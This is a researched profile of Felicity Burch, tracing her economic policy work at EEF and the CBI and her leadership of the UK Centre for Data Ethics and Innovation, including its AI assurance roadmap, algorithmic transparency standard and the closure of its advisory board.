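# Felicity Burch: from business lobbying to the UK Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

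## Economist at EEF and policy director at the CBI, to July 2021

Felicity Burch is a British economic policy specialist who moved from business lobbying into government. She was an economist at EEF, the manufacturers' organisation, then ran innovation and digital policy at the Confederation of British Industry (CBI). In 2021 she left to head the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government body concerned with the responsible use of data and artificial intelligence (AI). At the CBI she argued for more spending on research and development (R&D), for faster adoption of existing technology, and for companies to earn the public's trust in how they use data and AI.

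Two short accounts give the order of her posts. City A.M.'s *Government's data ethics centre poaches CBI digital director as new lead*, a news report of her CDEI appointment, puts EEF before the CBI. The AI Summit London's *Felicity Burch*, a speaker biography, covers the CBI and the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, the later name of the CDEI. Neither dates her time at EEF or the CBI, so the dates here come from documents that give her job title. Burch signed *UK manufacturing may be down, but we're not out* (2013) as an economist at EEF. CBI's *Mistrust in AI risks UK staggering behind in global tech race*, a press release of 8 August 2019, and a CBI response to the government's Innovation Strategy in July 2021 both describe her as a director. WIG's *Breakfast Briefing on Driving Innovation in Data and AI with Felicity Burch* (2022) places her at the CDEI the following spring.

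| Post | Start | End | Dated evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economist, EEF | Not given | Not given | In post in spring 2013 | Burch |
| Senior economist, EEF | Not given | Not given | None | City A.M. |
| Director of Innovation and Digital, CBI | Not given | Not given | In post on 8 August 2019 and in July 2021 | CBI (2019), CBI (2021) |
| Executive director, CDEI | Due August 2021 | Not given | In post on 24 May 2022 | City A.M., WIG |
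| Head of the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit | Not given | Not given | None (undated biography) | The AI Summit London |

"Not given" means that no source in that row gives the date. The longest gap is between spring 2013 and August 2019. She moved from EEF to the CBI at some point in those six years, and any more junior post she held at the CBI would also fall in that period.

### EEF

In evidence to the business department, EEF (2018) described itself as the representative voice of UK manufacturing, with over 5,000 member businesses and offices in Wales, Brussels and every English region. It is now called Make UK (Industrial Technology, *Industrial Strategy set to bring re-shoring bonanza*).

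In a 2013 article, Burch analysed the monthly output and trade figures when the economy looked close to a third dip into recession. Manufacturing had grown 0.8% in February after falling 1.9% in January. She calculated that output would have to rise another 1.6% in March to avoid a contraction over the quarter, and noted that it had risen by the same amount in December. She blamed weak demand abroad, above all in the eurozone, and saw markets beyond Europe as the solution. But in the latest month, goods exports to the EU had risen 0.6%, while those to the rest of the world had fallen 4.7%. She attributed the fall largely to the United States, where federal budget cuts had probably hit sales, and preferred the steadier three-month figure, which showed exports outside the EU up 2.6%. Some industries were also doing well, including electrical equipment, which had grown 9.1% in a year when manufacturing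 as a whole shrank 1.8%.

There is little other record of her EEF years. Her byline mentions a regular blog for EEF on economics and manufacturing, and City A.M. is the source for her senior title. In the article, she used official statistics alongside a survey of the association's own members, a practice she continued at the CBI. Such surveys are quick and draw on respondents' direct experience, but the association also lobbies for the members it surveys.

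### Her posts at the CBI

The CBI has a much wider membership and lobbies government for firms in every sector. City A.M. calls it the UK's largest business association. A later CBI paper on AI regulation lists representation in Washington, Brussels, Beijing and Delhi.

Her title at the CBI varies between documents. The 2019 press release gives it as "Director of Digital and Innovation". Burch (2020), in *What business wants from the UK's new R&D landscape*, an article for King's College London, puts innovation before digital, and the July 2021 statement shortens the title to "Director of Innovation". These are most likely names for the same job, since CBI statements from the months in between switch the order back and forth. It is less clear when she got the job. The CBI's innovation director in March 2017 was Tom Thackray, who is quoted in CBI's *Business innovators 'essential ingredient'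 to UK success* (2017). If that was the same post under an earlier name, she took it over within the next two and a half years.

The CBI also gave oral evidence to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee on technology, research and innovation. The CBI's listing does not name the witness, so the evidence cannot be attributed to Burch.

### The campaign for a research spending target

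In March 2017 the CBI called for business and the public sector together to raise the UK's total R&D spending from 1.7% of GDP to 3% by 2025. Governments usually measure research effort by this share of GDP.

By May 2019, the government had committed itself to a lower target with a later deadline: 2.4% by 2027, with 3% as a long-term ambition, according to the CBI's *The Changing Nature of R&D* (2019). The CBI welcomed this but said that, at the rate R&D spending was growing, the UK would not reach 2.4% until 2053, 26 years late. It proposed a published roadmap backed by public money, reasoning that public research spending has to come first because it draws in private spending.

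Burch took up the same theme under her own name in February 2020, in a King's College London article responding to *The road to 2.4 per cent*, a report by the former universities minister David Willetts. She wrote that investment had stayed at around 1.7% of GDP for thirty years, while the UK fell from one of the leading investors in the G7 to near the bottom. Business would have to do much of the work of raising it, and she mostly asked government to help firms do so.

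She first argued for a predictable, long-term framework for public R&D spending, because companies and universities plan their own investment around what the state says it will do. She also wanted government to use its purchasing to encourage innovation, and backed Willetts's idea of obliging departments to do so. In a 2018 CBI survey, only 5% of businesses agreed that public procurement encouraged innovation.

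She also argued that public money in the UK favoured basic research, while other countries put far more of theirs into work close to the market. She said universities should not lose by a change in this balance, because the extra money needed to reach 2.4% could go disproportionately to applied work through Innovate UK, the government's agency for business innovation. That avoids a quarrel with the universities only if the budget grows. With a flat budget, more money for applied work would mean less for basic research, which is the trade-off she hoped to avoid.

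The most original proposal was the "Catapult Quarter". Catapults are publicly supported centres where firms can develop and test new technology. The CBI proposed building districts around them, or around similar research organisations, with funding for joint R&D, staff to deal with businesses, and special regulatory allowances. Burch thought these districts could attract foreign research investment and spread innovation more evenly across the country. She closed by asking that the budget of 11 March 2020 include the long-term framework, more money for Innovate UK's open grants, and the funds to join Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, as a full associate.

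The government later promised to raise public R&D spending to £22 billion a year by 2024/25. In a submission on the coming Innovation Strategy, CBI (2021) called this a historic uplift, and in July 2021 Burch said that the commitment sent an important signal to business. The £22 billion covers only public money, which ministers control, whereas the 2.4% target also depends on what thousands of companies decide to spend.

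City A.M. wrote that Burch led the CBI's "successful campaign" for a government commitment to an R&D target, but gave no source, date or figure. The campaign was successful in a narrow sense, because the CBI asked for a target and the government adopted one, although it was lower and later than the CBI had wanted. Her leadership is harder to confirm. Thackray spoke for the CBI at the launch in March 2017, and the 2019 report has a foreword by Matthew Fell, the chief UK policy director, and lists Ollie Diss, a policy adviser, as its contact. The AI Summit London says only that she "worked on" public R&D spending. She may still have run the campaign internally, since lobby groups tend to put their most senior people in front of the press. But the claim rests on one newspaper sentence, and her signed contribution dates from after the government had set the target and deals with how to meet it.

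### Technology adoption and "From ostrich to magpie"

Research spending mainly affects firms that invent things, but the CBI thought the larger productivity problem lay with other firms. It explained why in *From ostrich to magpie* (2017), which it produced with analytical support from the consultancy McKinsey. The report calls a firm a magpie if it has the skill and the will to adopt tools and management methods that other firms have already proved, and an ostrich if it sticks with what it knows. The tools are cloud computing, mobile devices, cyber security and enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which ties together a company's orders, stock and accounts.

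The UK was well behind on these. In 2015 the share of its firms using cloud computing was nearly 30 percentage points below the best in Europe, and for ERP the gap was around 40 points. Companies with below-median productivity employed about 69% of UK workers, compared with 65% in France and 60% in Germany. The CBI also relied on a McKinsey Global Institute estimate that at least 55% of future productivity growth in developed economies would come from firms catching up with existing best practice. Yet public support went almost entirely to science and to bringing new products to market, and the CBI called adoption the "blindspot" in innovation policy.

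The report's best example of why buying equipment is not enough comes from Barclays. In 2012 the bank gave its branches 10,000 tablet computers, and a couple of months later found that only about 15% of staff were using them. Most of the others were embarrassed that they did not know how. Barclays decided that more training from head office would not solve this, and asked the confident minority to teach their colleagues. The CBI concluded more generally that UK firms train people reasonably well but are poor at building know-how into routines and manuals, and that their managers are too averse to risk.

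It addressed five recommendations to government:

- Make the spread of existing technology a central theme of the Industrial Strategy, with measurable targets and bodies answerable for them.
- Run a competition for local pilots that test different kinds of practical support for firms.
- Tie the future funding of Local Enterprise Partnerships, the regional bodies that joined councils and businesses, to their record on adoption.
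- Campaign for five technologies that every company could adopt. The CBI gave criteria for choosing the five but did not name them.
- Set up a website on the model of TripAdvisor where firms could compare technologies, suppliers and support services.

The CBI's headline claim was that more magpies would add over £100 billion to the UK's gross value added, a measure of economic output close to GDP. The figure is a scenario rather than a forecast, based on lagging firms improving until the spread of productivity among UK companies looked more like Germany's. The CBI also used it when describing the Productivity Leadership Group, business leaders who included the CBI's own director-general, Carolyn Fairbairn. The CBI printed no calculation for the figure, gave no date by which the gain would arrive, and did not estimate how much of it the five recommendations would deliver.

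An endnote does give the working for a companion claim, that the same shift could cut income inequality by 5%. It combines a 9.8% rise in productivity with a rule of thumb that wages rise about half as fast as output, which gives a pay rise of roughly 5%. It then applies that rise to a household near the bottom of the income scale, on £244 a week, but not to one near the top, on £946, so the ratio between their incomes falls from 3.9 to 3.7. The result depends on that assumption, because the ratio would not change if both households received the rise.

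Burch's name does not appear in *From ostrich to magpie*. The contact is Patrick Day, a senior policy adviser, and the senior CBI figure quoted is Fairbairn. The paper is evidence of the CBI policy that Burch went on to represent, but it would be wrong to treat it as her work. City A.M. and her conference biography both list technology adoption among her subjects, and the CBI kept campaigning for it while she was director. In May 2021 the CBI proposed "Accelerate UK", a new council within UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research, to run national strategy and funding for adoption. The CBI still described adoption as a policy blind spot, three and a half years after the paper.

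*Leader Perspective*, which Burch wrote for FutureDotNow, a coalition that promotes digital skills, is more about people than technology. It is undated but looks back on a year of the pandemic. In the CBI's 2020 technology survey, 83% of firms said they were investing in innovation to raise productivity, mostly in video conferencing and cloud computing, both established technologies. Burch argued that new technology needs new skills, and cited a CBI estimate that the UK would have to spend around £130 billion on retraining by 2030. She said employers should plan for their share of that. She wanted the government to provide a more flexible levy that firms could spend on a broader range of training, a tax credit for small companies that train staff, and support for the people with the greatest need. She warned that skills gaps and inequality would widen without these measures.

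### Trust in data and the ethics of AI

Firms will also hold back from a technology if their customers distrust it, and the CBI took up AI ethics for this reason. In August 2019 it published a guide for members, *AI: Ethics into Practice*. According to the guide's web page, *AI ethics into practice*, companies were already trying to behave more ethically, but the discussion focused on principles while firms were using AI to pick out job candidates and detect fraud. The press release summarised the advice as "embed, engage, explain". Firms should build AI into their governance, for example through ethics boards with real authority. They should encourage staff to challenge bias in data and make sure that design teams are diverse. They should also tell consumers when an AI system is making a decision and how it uses their data.

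The CBI presented all this as good business. *Navigating emerging ethical issues in AI*, which launched the guide, cited the CBI's own research that a company's treatment of personal data matters most to customers deciding where to spend. It added that biased algorithms lose money and that staff without a voice tend to leave. On this reasoning, trust becomes a competitive advantage. The argument works best where people can see what a company does with their data and can go elsewhere. It is weaker for the job candidates mentioned on the CBI's own web page, who may never learn that software turned them down and, not being customers, cannot take their business elsewhere.

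Burch spoke for the guide in the press. In City A.M.'s *Public mistrust in AI ‘puts UK tech dominance at risk’*, she said the government had set the right tone by creating the CDEI, "but it’s up to business to put ethics into practice". Relocate Magazine's *Involve staff in AI projects, urges CBI* has a longer version of the quotation, in which she admits that ethics "can be an intimidating word". Two years later she was about to take charge of the CDEI.

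Burch took the same line in her response to the National Data Strategy, the government's 2020 plan for data in the economy and public services. She welcomed the strategy and wanted the lessons of the pandemic to inform the recovery, with data used in a way that "commands trust and empowers people" (CBI, 2020). The response, which the CBI published on 9 September 2020, was short and made no proposals.

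When the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British trade unions, reported on AI at work in March 2021, Burch replied in the CBI's *Our response to the TUC's AI at work report* (2021). She accepted that employers could use AI for decisions that change lives, from job interviews to performance reviews, and called it crucial to have the right legal framework, "from employment law to data protection". This went a little further than her position in 2019, when she had left the practice of ethics to business, but she did not say whether existing law was good enough or what she would change. In the rest of her response, she called on employers to engage closely with staff, invest in governance, and keep people learning.

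## Appointment to the CDEI and its new direction, 2021 to 2022

The government announced the CDEI in the 2017 Autumn Budget and published its terms of reference on 20 November 2018. According to DCMS's response to a public consultation, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), the new body would look for gaps in the governance of data and AI, set out best practice, and advise ministers on what to change. It could not make or enforce rules, and most respondents agreed that it should not become a regulator.

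The CDEI was formally an advisory committee of DCMS, staffed by civil servants, and its chair had to agree each year's work programme with the Secretary of State. But its terms of reference required it to give "independent, impartial" advice, and the government promised to put it on a statutory footing later. Until then, ministers would lay its annual report before Parliament and respond to its main recommendations within six months.

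Roger Taylor, founder of the health data firm Dr Foster, was the CDEI's first chair, from July 2018 to July 2021. Over those three years its staff grew from 3 to 46, according to *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2021), the CDEI's review of its early work. The budget rose from £2.5 million in 2019/20 to £4.5 million in 2021/22.

The CDEI's two largest early projects were government-commissioned reviews. The first, in February 2020, covered online targeting, the use of personal data to choose the advertisements and content each person sees. The CDEI found too few ways to hold the big platforms to account, and recommended a regulator with powers to demand information and audit algorithms. Oliver Dowden wrote in DCMS's *Letter from Secretary of State to Roger Taylor* (2021) that this work had significantly informed online safety policy.

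The second review, in November 2020, examined algorithmic bias in policing, local government, financial services and recruitment. It concluded that organisations remain responsible for decisions they hand to an algorithm. It also called for a legal duty on public bodies to be open about the algorithms behind significant decisions. This recommendation led to the transparency standard that Burch's team later worked on.

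### The appointment and the new board

DCMS advertised for an executive director in February 2021, when Oliver Buckley held the post. Civil Service World's *DCMS upgrades Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation role* (2021) reported that the job had a more senior civil service grade than before, up to 50 staff, a salary of £93,000 to £115,000, and a fixed term of 18 months with a possible extension. On 12 July, Civil Service World's *Latest civil service & public affairs moves* listed Burch as the next executive director, starting in August. Her exact start date is not on record, but she was writing publicly in the role by 10 September. On the advertised terms, her contract would have run to about February 2023 before any extension.

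City A.M. had expected Burch to work with a new chair. The government had not found one by September, so Edwina Dunn, the deputy chair, became interim chair. On 10 September the minister John Whittingdale announced a new board and a new role for the CDEI. According to UK Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2021), its main job would now be "operationalising government's data and AI policy". Whittingdale also dropped the plan to put the CDEI on a statutory footing, and it would no longer report to Parliament separately from DCMS.

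The board had twelve members, including Rumman Chowdhury of Twitter, Jessica Lennard of Visa and Martin Hosken of the software company VMware. Others came from law, public services and civil society. According to the CDEI's *Advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2021), members advised on projects, helped to set priorities among them and found partners, but did not control the budget or sign off publications. In a post on the day of the announcement, the CDEI conceded that it needed to improve the board's diversity.

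The *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Minutes* record that Burch attended the board's first meeting on 27 October. Members discussed the coming AI assurance roadmap, then split into groups to suggest where the CDEI could have the most effect. Burch told them the conversation would guide later decisions about the CDEI's work.

Much of the new direction was in place before Burch arrived. In its July review, the CDEI had chosen data sharing, public sector innovation and AI assurance as its themes for the coming year. Taylor's foreword contrasted the search for principles in 2018 with the current problem of applying them, and Burch used very similar words two months later. The programme also suited the case she had made at the CBI for trust in data.

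### The September blog post

Burch explained the programme in *Enabling trustworthy innovation to thrive in the UK*, a CDEI blog post of 10 September 2021. There were already plenty of principles for AI, and more than 50 countries had adopted those of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Burch thought it was harder to embed such values in how organisations work. She wrote that many organisations lacked the information and skills to use data in ways that would keep the public's trust, and that some gave up on innovation as a result.

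Her economic argument is that good governance would increase innovation, because people support wider use of a technology if they trust the way it is governed. Without that trust, they are less likely to use new products or share the data needed to build them, and organisations become less willing to invest. In her view, the CDEI could help by developing and testing good governance with partners.

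She named three areas of work, each tied to a priority of the National Data Strategy:

- **Responsible data sharing.** The CDEI was working with the business department on Smart Data schemes, and with DCMS on the Online Safety Data Initiative. She hoped that others could copy the forms of data governance these produced.
- **AI assurance.** With the government's Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, it was working to build ethical checks into the future rules for self-driving vehicles. It was also writing guidance on recruitment tools with the Recruitment and Employment Confederation.
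- **Data and AI in the public sector.** It was helping Police Scotland to design governance for data-driven policing and the Ministry of Defence to write ethical principles for AI. Another partner was the Department for Education, on guidance for councils that use data analytics in children's social care.

Burch promised to share the lessons so that the projects would have a wider effect. The plan depended on this, because a staff of about 50 could work directly with only a few organisations.

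### Public attitudes and the argument from trust

The CDEI soon had its own data to check her argument against. It began a regular survey of public attitudes in December 2021, and its *Public Attitudes to Data and AI Tracker Survey* (2022) reported the first wave. The CDEI surveyed 4,257 UK adults online and, by telephone, 200 people who had little confidence with digital services. The figures below are for the online group.

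The most useful part is an experiment on data sharing. Each person saw six pairs of imaginary requests for data and chose the one in each pair they would be more willing to accept. The requests varied in who wanted the data, what it was, whether it identified the person, what it was for, and how strict the rules were. If a feature made no difference, people would choose requests with it about half the time. They chose requests from the NHS 69% of the time, those from big technology companies 42%, and those from social media companies 36%. People also preferred strict rules to looser ones, and were much less willing to share where there were no rules.

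This supports Burch's view that governance affects willingness to share data. But the NHS's involvement had a larger effect than any other feature, including strict rules, and a company cannot acquire the NHS's reputation by improving its governance.

Only 36% trusted social media companies to act in their interests, yet most respondents used social media on most days. The CDEI suggested that they may be resigned to sharing data in order to use the service. Distrust probably matters more where people can easily refuse. In the summer of 2021, a plan for new ways to share GP records set off a campaign on Twitter, and about 27,000 tweets linked to a page explaining how to opt out. The campaign shows that sharing even health data can meet resistance, though the number of tweets does not measure how many patients withdrew their data.

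The claim about investment has weaker support, because a survey of the public cannot measure what firms do. The CDEI's evidence from business was that over a fifth of organisations planning to introduce AI named uncertainty about regulation and legal responsibility as a barrier. Clearer rules might resolve that uncertainty even if the public did not trust AI.

In the CDEI's *Monitoring how public attitudes towards data and AI vary over time* (2022), 52% of respondents also said they knew little or nothing about how organisations used data about them. More expected AI to be good for large businesses (48%) than for minority groups (26%). *Who cares what the public think?* (2022), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies data and AI, cites the survey's finding that 31% thought the digital sector was regulated enough to protect them and 30% did not.

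Taylor had drawn a different lesson from earlier CDEI polling, in which only 8% of people thought they benefited directly from the government's use of data about them. In *Reflections from Roger Taylor*, Taylor (2021) advised the public sector to use AI for everyday problems such as finding a job or managing a pension. He did not object in principle to predictive tools in policing or child protection, but thought that high-stakes uses were never likely to build trust. Several of the public sector projects that Burch listed were in these high-stakes areas. By Taylor's reasoning they were a poor way to build public trust, although they may well have needed the CDEI's help most.

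The CDEI surveyed 4,320 adults in the summer of 2022 and 4,225 in August 2023. After the fourth wave, of more than 5,000 people, *DSIT survey on public's attitudes to AI reveals 'fears and concerns'* (Trendall, 2024) reported that concerns still dominated perceptions of AI. Many people had also chosen words like "worry" and "scary" to describe it in 2021. The surveys give no sign that the CDEI's work made the public less worried, though it could hardly have changed national opinion by itself, particularly once ChatGPT had drawn so much attention to AI.

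### The AI assurance roadmap

On 8 December 2021 the CDEI published its plan for AI assurance, *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem*. The roadmap divides assurance into two tasks: finding out whether an AI system is trustworthy, and then giving other people evidence of how it behaves in a form they can use.

The CDEI expected a market to do most of this. Professional services firms and start-ups would supply audits, certificates and impact assessments, alongside public sector assurance bodies. Regulators could also do some of the checking, as the Information Commissioner's Office already did for data protection. Demand would come from along the supply chain. A company buying an AI system would want evidence from the system's developer, and would need to pass some of it on. *Enabling trustworthy innovation by assuring AI systems* (2021), a CDEI post published with the roadmap,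 gives the example of a job applicant whose CV an AI tool has sifted.

The roadmap covers six areas:

| Area | Position in 2021 | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Limited, and mostly about risks to reputation | Firms learn which risks they answer for, and ask for evidence |
| Market | New, fragmented and focused on developers' needs | Government, regulators and firms fill gaps in skills and incentives |
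| Standards | Many efforts, often of little use for assurance | Common measures of risk, and management standards for certification |
| Profession | No agreed model | Accreditation and professional bodies develop routes into the work |
| Regulation | Promising work by a few regulators | Regulators turn their concerns into requirements that assessors can check |
| Independent research | Weak links with industry | Firms give outside researchers more access |

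The CDEI promised a guide for practitioners and support for a new AI Standards Hub. It would bring together accreditation and professional bodies, including the UK Accreditation Service and the chartered accountants' institute, to work out who should oversee those who assess AI systems. It would also advise on the government's coming white paper on AI regulation and include assurance in its projects with police forces, councils and defence organisations.

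The goal was a thriving assurance industry within five years, by December 2026. The CDEI thought the industry could be worth billions of pounds if it grew as cyber security had. The cyber security industry employed 43,000 full-time workers in the UK in 2019 and contributed nearly £4 billion to the economy.

The plan's weak point was demand, because few firms were asking for assurance in 2021 and the CDEI had no power to make them. The markets it compared AI assurance with were not all voluntary, since the law requires many companies to have their accounts audited and sets safety rules for food and aircraft. Taylor had compared AI to a medicine, whose buyers cannot judge for themselves whether it works. That is a good argument for independent testing, but medicines regulators require the tests before a drug goes on sale. The CDEI hoped that regulators would create demand by setting requirements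 that firms could demonstrate they had met, so much of the plan depended on them. A year later, *From Roadmap to Reality* (2022) set out what industry had told the CDEI about assurance, still as part of a "light-touch" approach to governance.

### The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard

The Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), part of the Cabinet Office, developed the Algorithmic Transparency Standard with the CDEI's support and published it in November 2021. The standard gives public bodies a common form for publishing what an algorithmic tool does and how they use it.

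Members of the public helped shape the form over three weeks of focus groups and online discussions. They wanted two levels of detail, as CDDO's *What is our new Algorithmic Transparency Standard?* (2021) explains. Tier 1 is for general readers and, in CDDO's *Algorithmic Transparency Standard v1.1* (2021), includes the tool's name and a basic description of how and why the organisation uses it. Tier 2 is for specialists, such as academics and journalists, and covers how the tool works and the data used to train it, according to National Technology News' *Gov national standard to tackle algorithmic bias*.

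Pilots began in January 2022. According to the CDEI's *Piloting the national algorithmic transparency standard* (2022), a public sector team had an introductory session, then a workshop on how the form applied to its chosen tool. It wrote a first draft with help from CDDO and CDEI staff, and discussed the experience at an evaluation workshop. In October the two organisations put a revised version of the standard on GitHub, a site for sharing code and documents, and invited more comments, as the CDEI's *Developing the Algorithmic Transparency Standard in the open* (2022) records.

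In Government Transformation Magazine's *CDDO publishes pioneering algorithmic transparency standards*, Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute called the standard "an important step". The CDEI's bias review had asked for a legal duty, but participation was at first voluntary for public bodies. In September 2023 a former member of the advisory board complained in The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers* that central government had not widely adopted the standard and that ministers had failed to promote it in their AI white paper. The article reported the board's closure that month.

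Reporting became mandatory for central government departments and arm's-length bodies in 2025. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an undated article on the OECD's AI policy site that refers to a summit held in 2026, reports 125 published records. Departments had also met a target to publish records by the end of 2025 for every relevant tool they had identified by that March. The target excluded their associated public bodies and relied on departments to identify their own tools. The requirement came more than four years after the CDEI recommended one, and it does not cover councils or police forces, two of the sectors in the original review.

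### From adviser to delivery partner

Ministers had wanted the CDEI to concentrate on putting policy into practice, and critics thought it lost independence by doing so. In the 2018 consultation, before Burch's appointment, some charities and academics had already doubted that a body with close links to business could challenge unethical practice, while some businesses feared it would pay too little attention to innovation.

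medConfidential, a group that campaigns for the privacy of health records, argued in *Office of the Data and Information Commission* (2020) that the CDEI should add lay members and prove that it worked before becoming a statutory body. It said a broader range of advice would give government more assurance that the views on data reaching a project were well grounded and went beyond what the project's team was willing to hear. The 2021 board brought in more experts, but its role was to support the CDEI's projects, so it did little to address that concern.

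A former senior official, speaking anonymously in 2023, told The Record that staff had originally assumed the CDEI would leave government or gain a statutory footing. After several changes of prime minister and secretary of state, the official said, ministers "weren't invested in what we were doing". This is one insider's account, but the staff's assumption fits the government's written promises of 2018.

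The government argued that the CDEI needed a different structure because it now had a different job. In his September 2021 statement, Whittingdale said that its existing status as an expert committee was adequate for practical work with partners, and that Parliament could examine it like any other part of DCMS. Ministers later repeated the point in a written answer, published in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media & Sport*. They called a team of civil servants with an expert board "effective", and cited the defence and self-driving vehicle projects.

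The change was smaller in practice than the criticism suggests, since DCMS had always employed the staff and agreed the programme. But the CDEI lost the prospect of legal independence and of an annual report that would have given Parliament an account of its advice. MPs could still call its executive director to give evidence, and on 8 June 2022 Burch appeared before the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee for its inquiry into digital data, *The Right to Privacy* (2022).

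## From the CDEI to the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, 2023 to 2026

On 24 January 2023 the CDEI's departing chair described it as "a key part of DCMS". On 7 February the prime minister created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) from parts of DCMS and the business department (DSIT, 2025), and the CDEI moved there under Burch. Former DCMS staff did not move to DSIT's payroll until spring 2024, according to a note to DSIT's staff lists.

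By then the CDEI had organised its work into three programmes: AI assurance, algorithmic transparency and responsible data access. In *Reflections from the CDEI Advisory Board* (2023), Dunn, the departing chair, says that one of her priorities had been to pay more attention to innovation in private companies, alongside the public sector projects. She thought many innovators lacked confidence that they could use data in a lawful and trustworthy way. Burch had made a similar argument in 2021. Dunn added that some private organisations were already considering how to copy the transparency standard.

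### The advisory board closes

Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, replaced Dunn as interim chair. The board closed on 9 September 2023. The CDEI's official notice gives the date but no reason. Its post later that month, *Championing responsible innovation* (2023), says that the members' terms had ended. The Record's headline that September instead said the government had "quietly" sacked its independent AI advisers.

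The dates favour the CDEI's version. Ministers had announced the board on 10 September 2021, so it lasted almost exactly two years, and Dunn had written in January that Lawrence would chair it until September. This suggests a fixed term had ended, but that would explain only why those members left. Ministers could have reappointed them or found new ones, and the CDEI did not say why they did neither.

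The board had already shrunk from twelve members in 2021 to eight in the last published list. The eight included Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, James Plunkett of the advice charity Citizens Advice, and Marion Oswald, a legal academic who chaired a police data ethics committee in the West Midlands. The board had only ever advised, so closing it removed no formal check, but the CDEI lost a standing group of outsiders who knew its projects and could criticise them. Dunn recalled that their feedback was "sometimes fairly robust".

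Four members wrote warm farewells for the CDEI's post. Lawrence argued that AI needs expertise from universities, industry, government and charities because its problems are social as well as technical. He added that policymakers then have to fit that advice to political and economic conditions, which he thought the CDEI did well. Oswald was more pointed, saying that governments needed "constructive, critical friends" and that the transparency standard should be better known and more widely adopted across the public sector. She also used the word "disbanding", and hoped that the CDEI would keep its distinct identity without a board. The CDEI promised to keep seeking expert views "in an agile way", but did not say who would give them or how often.

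### The techUK interview

Burch gave her fullest account of the CDEI under its new department in Daniels's *Institutions of Innovation* (2023), an interview on 18 October for techUK, the trade association for British technology companies. She said the CDEI's purpose was to enable "innovation that wouldn’t otherwise happen" by equipping organisations to use AI responsibly and making them more ready to invest in it. Standards and guidance would reduce uncertainty and improve staff skills, and prize challenges would open up new ways of sharing data. The CDEI's research on public attitudes supported much of this work. She gave the example of the transparency standard, which the CDEI had based on what people said they needed to know about algorithms.

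She described a body that now mainly carried out DSIT's policies, including the National Data Strategy and the National AI Strategy. She did not mention the board that had closed the month before, or advising ministers on gaps in the law, one of the CDEI's main tasks when it began.

As evidence that organisations needed help, she said that 19% of those already using AI and data-driven technology saw uncertainty about regulation as a barrier to innovation. She named no source. The most likely one is the CDEI's 2021 Business Innovation Survey, which covered sellers, users and non-users of AI, but this is unconfirmed. The CDEI's *Addressing barriers to responsible innovation* (2021) also has a figure of 19%, but for businesses that regularly used data-driven technology and lacked the in-house skills for ethical governance. The two barriers may have had the same percentage, or the figure in the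 interview may belong to the skills barrier. If the figure comes from 2021, it was two years old when Burch used it and predates ChatGPT.

Other barriers were at least as common. ITPro's *Most UK businesses say data regulations are stifling AI innovation* reports on a CDEI-commissioned survey of 1,000 businesses, possibly the same one. Of those surveyed, 43% said limited technological capabilities kept them from investing in AI, and 23% had difficulty getting good data. Guidance on governance does little for a company without the technology. But according to the CDEI, 78% of businesses that had deployed data-driven technology extensively saw a need for more legal guidance on collecting, using and sharing data. Burch's case for guidance is therefore stronger for heavy users of AI than for the many firms that had yet to start.

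She said the CDEI's main priority for the next 12 months was to increase the uptake of tools for trustworthy AI across government and industry. Methods for checking AI systems already existed, but more organisations needed to use them. The CBI had faced the same problem with technology adoption. She set no target for uptake.

### AI assurance after the roadmap

Much of the interview is about AI assurance. Burch says the CDEI launched its assurance roadmap at a techUK summit in 2020, but the CDEI actually published it on 8 December 2021. The CDEI then asked companies what was stopping them from using assurance, and published the results in December 2022 as *Industry temperature check*.

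That study presents assurance as a toolbox of technical standards, governance standards and impact assessments, with certification to follow only "possibly in the longer-term". This was cautious, given that in the roadmap certification was meant to help build the market. The caution was reasonable because an assessor can certify a system only against an agreed standard, and according to the roadmap many existing standards were of little use for this.

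Companies wanted, among other things, guidance that was easy to find, so the CDEI invited them to submit case studies of their own practice, which it would collect with techUK. The resulting Portfolio of AI Assurance Techniques was out by the time of the interview. Burch also credited a symposium that the CDEI and techUK had held one July, where technology companies gave their views on assurance methods and technical standards. She recommended the portfolio to anyone who designs, develops, deploys or buys AI systems.

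The case studies cover methods such as impact assessment and performance testing. An impact assessment examines whom a system could affect and how, usually before the system goes into use. A performance test measures what the system does, for example how often it makes mistakes on new data. A buyer may need both, because even a thorough impact assessment does not prove that the software works, and an accurate system can still do harm if an organisation uses it for the wrong decision.

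Real examples help buyers know what evidence to ask suppliers for. But companies volunteered the examples, so the portfolio over-represents firms that already do assurance and want customers to know it, and it cannot be used to measure how common assurance is. It also puts no pressure on companies whose customers never ask for evidence, so the lack of demand, which was the roadmap's weak point, remained.

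### The two innovation challenges

For some problems the CDEI thought that guidance was not enough and organisations needed better techniques. It ran two competitions to encourage them.

The first, which it ran with the US government, was for privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs). These allow organisations to learn from sensitive data while limiting what anyone can find out about the people in it. With one PET, federated learning, several banks could each train a shared fraud detection model on their own computers and exchange only the changes to the model, without handing over their customers' records. These changes can still reveal something about individuals, so developers may encrypt them or add random noise, although too much noise makes the model less accurate.

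Dunn saw PETs as a way for innovators to use good data that would otherwise be off limits. She named SWIFT, the network banks use to send payment instructions, and the American bank BNY Mellon among the large companies the CDEI had worked with. In January 2023 she expected the challenge to have winners later that year. Burch cited the challenge in October as an example of "pushing the boundaries of what is currently possible" in data sharing, but did not mention the prize money or the results. The CDEI also helped organisations use existing PETs. It published an interactive adoption guide and a collection of real uses, according to *Benjamin Moore*, Kisaco Research's biography of the adviser who led the data access programme.

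The second competition, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, dealt with bias in AI systems in real use. The advisory board had helped design it, and in late September 2023 the CDEI still called it "upcoming". Burch said the CDEI was working on it with UK Research and Innovation and the Catapults, the technology centres that in 2020 she had wanted to build innovation districts around. She gave no budget for this challenge either.

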